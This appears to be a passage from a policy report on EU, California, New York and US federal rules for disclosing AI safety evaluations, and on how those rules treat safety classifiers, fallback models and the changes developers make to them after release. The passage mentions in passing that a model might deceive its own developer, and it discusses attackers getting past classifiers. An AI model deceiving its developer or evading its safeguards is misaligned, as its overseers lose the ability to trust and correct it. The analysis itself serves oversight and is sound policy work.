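| A vetted biologist | The same weights with only the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted | Vetting covers biology, and classifiers cover hacking |
| A thief | The weights alone | The model lacks the dangerous skill, or security prevents the theft |

The branches can share one set of tests run with the safeguards off, because the weights are the same in every row. But the developer has to repeat the tests of the safeguards for each form of the service, and again when that form changes, so each new way of offering a model adds to the work of showing that it is safe.

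## What laws and regulators ask for

Developers must now give governments some of their safety evidence. Most of the rules apply to a "model", so what they require depends largely on whether that word covers a safety classifier or a fallback. The table shows the status of the main rules in early December 2026.

| Rules | What they regulate | Evaluation details required | Who gets them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
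| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The most advanced general-purpose models, including versions with different safeguards | Methods, results, sample outputs, and risks with and without safeguards | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed | Duties in force; the code is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | The public | In force since 1 January 2026 |
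| New York's RAISE Act | The same models as in California | The same summaries | The public | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Models with advanced hacking abilities | Early access to the model | Federal agencies | Voluntary framework finished but unpublished |

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes these duties as already in force and a code of practice as a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code. The Act's timetable allows the European Commission to start fining providers of these models in August 2026.

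The part of the code on dangerous capabilities, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to models, not AI systems. However, its definition of a model includes the model's other versions, such as "versions with different safety and/or security mitigations". Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would therefore count as two versions of one model. Signatories must also consider the other software the model is likely to run with.

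Before release, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report. For a service with routing or fallbacks, the most useful contents are:

- the versions on the market, and how their safeguards and risks differ
- the system prompt
- how the company ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and how scores compare across versions and settings
- the risks with safeguards in place, compared with the risks when testers draw out the model's full abilities
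- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would make that reasoning fail

This is far more than most published evaluations disclose. Test teams must also have the resources to look for refusals that make a model seem less capable than it is. But the code does not require a fallback rate, and five samples are a poor substitute. If 20.9% of trials fall back, as in Anthropic's Terminal-Bench test of Fable 5, five random samples have a 31% chance of including no fallbacks (0.791⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples only if it has reason to suspect they would be useful.

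Signatories must also keep a detailed description of how the model fits into larger systems and how the software components feed into each other. The AI Office can request it for ten years after release. A good description would cover the router and the fallback rules, but not which model answered a particular request.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Schmalbach notes that Article 13 requires providers to give the businesses that deploy these systems enough information to interpret the systems' output. Route receipts could supply some of this information, but Schmalbach does not claim that they would be enough to comply.

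### California and New York

California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A developer can meet these requirements by publishing the information in a system card.

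Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts these public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. The public in California gets much less detail than the EU's AI Office. California's law does not require developers to disclose the exact version tested, the settings, the number of runs or the fallback rate. A developer could comply with a summary that doesn't reveal whether the classifiers were on. Developers may also redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, if they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

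The definitions in California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), set a higher threshold for training compute than the EU does. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU threshold but below California's, however capable it is. As training becomes more efficient, more of the strongest models could fall between the two thresholds. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

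New York copied most of California's law when it rewrote its RAISE Act in March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), lawmakers removed the original version's requirement for a yearly independent audit. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million for any violation in California.

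The most important difference for evaluators is that section 1429 of the new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The office could therefore try to require fallback counts without a new law. A separate bill would require the office to set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) lists that bill as in committee since May.

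Both states also require reports of "critical safety incidents", but a failed safeguard seldom qualifies. Unless a model deceives its own developer, the definition requires actual harm, such as an injury. The lapse in which Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on some contractor platforms would not have qualified unless someone had been hurt. A jailbreak that researchers find before criminals do would not qualify either.

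### Federal testing and the withdrawal of Fable 5

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this program to create a licensing requirement.

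The order doesn't specify whether agencies should test a model with its safeguards on or off. That choice could determine whether a model like Fable 5 is covered, since it does well on hacking tasks only with its classifiers off. The order also doesn't require reporting of changes after release.

Ten days after the order, the government instead used its export-control powers to ban foreigners from using Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Anthropic then withdrew both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Selected partners got Mythos 5 back first, and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July with its new classifier. Anthropic announced no change to the weights. Regulators accepted the same weights with some users or safeguards but not with others.

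The action drew criticism from people who disagree about how much regulation AI needs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that voluntary testing had turned into involuntary preapproval, and cited OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request as a second example. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", but agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases. The lack of clear criteria also makes testing harder, because a developer can't know which configuration to test, or how strong its safeguards must be, if the government sets the standard after the release.

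The voluntary framework could have answered some of these questions. The administration finished it in August but has not published it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

There are also doubts about the independence of the Commerce Department's testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Anthropic had cited the center's tests as evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were strong. Political pressure on the center would make its future findings less useful in a safety case.

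### Retraining a classifier and replacing the fallback

Suppose a developer leaves a model's weights unchanged but retrains its biology classifier to block fewer requests and replaces the fallback model with a stronger one. Anthropic had made both changes to Fable 5 by August 2026. The table assumes that the model is above every threshold and that the developer has signed the EU code.

| Rules | New evaluation? | Notice? | Main uncertainty |
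|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, if the change materially undermines the safety justification | In that case, an updated report to the AI Office | How much a safeguard must change |
| SB 53 | Only if the developer's own framework requires it | A public report if the model is "substantially modified" | Whether a classifier is part of the model |
| RAISE Act | None yet; from January 2027, as in California | None yet; from January 2027, as in California | Any rules the new office adopts |
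| Executive Order 14409 | None in the order | None in the order | The contents of the unpublished framework |

The EU code comes closest to covering the case. Signatories must update the Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before making the change available. They must then give the AI Office access to the report within five business days, although signatories acting in good faith can have up to 15 more if they submit an interim version.

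The code treats versions with different safeguards as versions of the model, so unchanged weights don't settle the question. If the company argued that the model was safe because the old classifier stopped nearly all dangerous biology questions, a classifier that stops fewer of them could undermine that argument. The company would not have to repeat its tests of the weights, since the code allows it to reuse assessments that are still appropriate. It would have to test whether attackers can get past the new classifier and check what users can get from the new fallback.

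The fallback model would normally have its own Model Report, but that report might cover only direct use, not a task that a stronger model has half finished. The code lets a company write one report for several models if it can't explain the risk controls for one without the others. A joint report would suit Fable 5 and its fallbacks.

A company could still argue that its change was too small to matter, because the code sets no numerical threshold for "materially" and the company's own list of conditions may be vague. A testable condition in that list, such as "the fallback model scores no higher than Opus 4.8 on our biology tests", would make this much clearer. Replacing the fallback with a model that scored higher would then count as grounds for an update.

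The code's rules on regular updates have a second gap. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models every six months, but not if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" are unchanged. This exemption doesn't mention safeguards directly, so a company might claim it after changing only a classifier. Elsewhere, the code lists model configurations among the sources of risk, which is a reason to reject that claim.

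Under SB 53, the answer depends on the meaning of "substantially modified", which the law does not define. Large developers have to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. People could reasonably disagree about whether a classifier counts. The law defines an AI model as a kind of "system" and defines model weights separately, so a model may be more than its weights. But the law identifies frontier models by the computing used to train them, and the examples of modifications it mentions, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both change the weights. Excluding classifiers therefore seems a somewhat more natural reading.

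In practice, whether a change requires a new report will probably depend on the developer's own framework. A large developer has to follow its framework, so if the framework promises a new report after any major safeguard change, the developer would have to publish one. A developer with a narrower rule could make the same change without publishing anything. This gives developers a reason to write narrow rules, and New York's law has the same weakness unless the new office corrects it.

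Both state laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could break this rule if it replaces a fallback model with a stronger one but keeps saying that the service gives no more dangerous help than the old model. It is less clear whether leaving an outdated system card online counts as "making" a statement. Adding a date and a note about the change would avoid the problem with little effort.

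None of these rules clearly distinguishes a stricter classifier from a looser one. The phrase "substantially modified" could apply equally to both. Fable 5's July classifier blocked more requests, so delaying it for paperwork could have prolonged a risk. The August biology classifier blocked fewer, so there was a stronger case for reviewing it in advance. The EU code may handle both cases correctly, because a stricter safeguard seldom undermines a safety justification.

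### Measurement guidance and advertised scores

Official guidance on measurement could make these reports more useful. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers the purpose of an evaluation, then how to run the tests and report the results, an order similar to the one ICH recommends for clinical trials. The guide is voluntary, but SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards and industry best practices. If a developer cites the guide in its framework, some of NIST's advice could become a commitment that the state can enforce.

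The state laws ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with a developer's framework. That ban would not cover an inflated coding score, but general consumer law might. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. A benchmark score can meet that test if the seller presents it as the performance of its service but buyers can't get that performance.

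If a company advertised Mythos 5's ProgramBench score as Fable 5's, the case against it would be strong, because another model does every ProgramBench task given to Fable 5. Buyers would be paying for work that Fable 5's own weights never do. Anthropic did not do this. A case based on Terminal-Bench would be weaker, since the seller could argue that the 3.7-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would change few customers' choices. A footnote about fallbacks might not protect the seller in either case, since the FTC expects important qualifications to be easy to notice.

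In 2019 Samsung settled a US class action over Galaxy S4 phones that ran faster when they detected certain benchmark apps. The case resembles the problem with AI evaluations because buyers saw scores from a configuration they did not get in ordinary use. Samsung denied wrongdoing, and the settlement sets no precedent for AI services.

A score that was accurate when published is harder to challenge. After Fable 5's debugging score dropped following the relaunch, a seller who kept advertising the June figure would have been at greater risk than one who had published it once with a date. Business buyers can protect themselves more directly with contracts that require notice when a classifier or fallback changes and let them cancel if the pass rate on their own sample of tasks drops by more than an agreed amount.

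### Who sees what in drug regulation

Drug regulation shows how a government can require detailed evidence without publishing all of it. A drug company gives the FDA data on individual trial participants and confidential details of how it makes the drug. Doctors and patients get a label with the approved uses, doses and side effects. Public registries contain summaries of many trials.

The FDA also requires companies to get permission before they make a major manufacturing change to an approved product. They must notify the agency of moderate changes, sometimes 30 days ahead, and list minor ones in an annual report. AI regulators could treat a looser biology classifier as a major change and a reworded fallback notice as a minor one.

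The comparison with drug regulation can mislead. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, but signatories of the EU code decide for themselves whether a model's risks are acceptable and then report their reasoning. An AI company can change its service for every user in an afternoon, and sometimes should, while a drug company can't alter the pills already in patients' homes. Publishing a classifier's blind spots could help an attacker, whereas publishing a drug's side effects protects patients. The victims of a cyberattack may never have used the AI system involved, but most of a drug's risk usually falls on the patient who takes it.

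### Four options for disclosure rules

The least burdensome rule would require a short public summary of which models answered and which safeguards were on, similar to the minimum disclosure proposed above for leaderboards. SB 53 already requires a public report, so a state could add the fallback count and the date of the last safeguard change. The likely objection is that a fixed list will soon be out of date. In *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025), Anthropic argued for minimum standards that leave room for the field to evolve. The objection is fair, since a list written a few years ago might have left out fallbacks. New York addresses this by letting an office update the requirements, though this gives developers less certainty.

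A second rule could require providers to keep confidential route records and give customers the records of their own requests. Privacy is a bigger concern than storage. If each record takes one kilobyte, a service that handles 10 million requests a day would store 10 gigabytes a day, or under 4 terabytes a year. But a record that a named person triggered a biology classifier at a certain time is sensitive even without the text of the question. The law could limit how long providers keep identifiable records and allow them to keep only counts after that, though investigators would then be less able to examine old incidents.

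Regulators could also test the service themselves, both as ordinary customers and with the safeguards off. This would be the strongest check on a company's claims, but it needs skilled staff. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU code supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the code. They expected the strictest duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. But Fable 5 changed about four times in the two months after its launch. If 15 companies each changed one model at that rate, the unit would have about 30 changes a month to consider and could test only the most important ones. Access to versions without safeguards would also make the regulator a target for spies, and the concerns about the US testing center show that companies may doubt a regulator's independence.

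A duty to give notice of material changes would do the most for the test case above, because an evaluator could see that an old result needed checking. Anthropic's 2025 proposal included a duty to update the system card when a model is "substantially revised", but that wording has the same ambiguity as SB 53. A clearer rule would name the triggers:

- a different fallback model
- a classifier that starts or stops covering a subject
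- a change of more than five percentage points in the share of a fixed set of test requests that reach the named model

For the last trigger, a company should compare each version with the last one it reported. If it compared each version only with the one before, it could make three changes of four points each and never report the total change of 12 points. The company should share the test requests with the regulator but otherwise keep them confidential, so that attackers can't study them.

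Rules could let a company install a stricter classifier immediately and report it within a few days, but require notice before the company loosens one. Many updates do both, for example by allowing more questions about lab results while blocking more about viruses. For these, the company would have to report the effect on each subject separately and give advance notice if the update would make any dangerous subject easier to ask about.

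Critics could reasonably object that frequent notices would bury the important ones and slow improvements for honest users. A long review of Fable 5's August update, for example, would have kept harmless health questions blocked. More broadly, the executive order rejects "overly burdensome regulation" as a threat to American innovation. Requiring notice but not approval would answer part of these objections, because the company could still release the update on the date it chose. The public notice could be a single dated line naming the subject and the fallback model, with the test results going only to the regulator.
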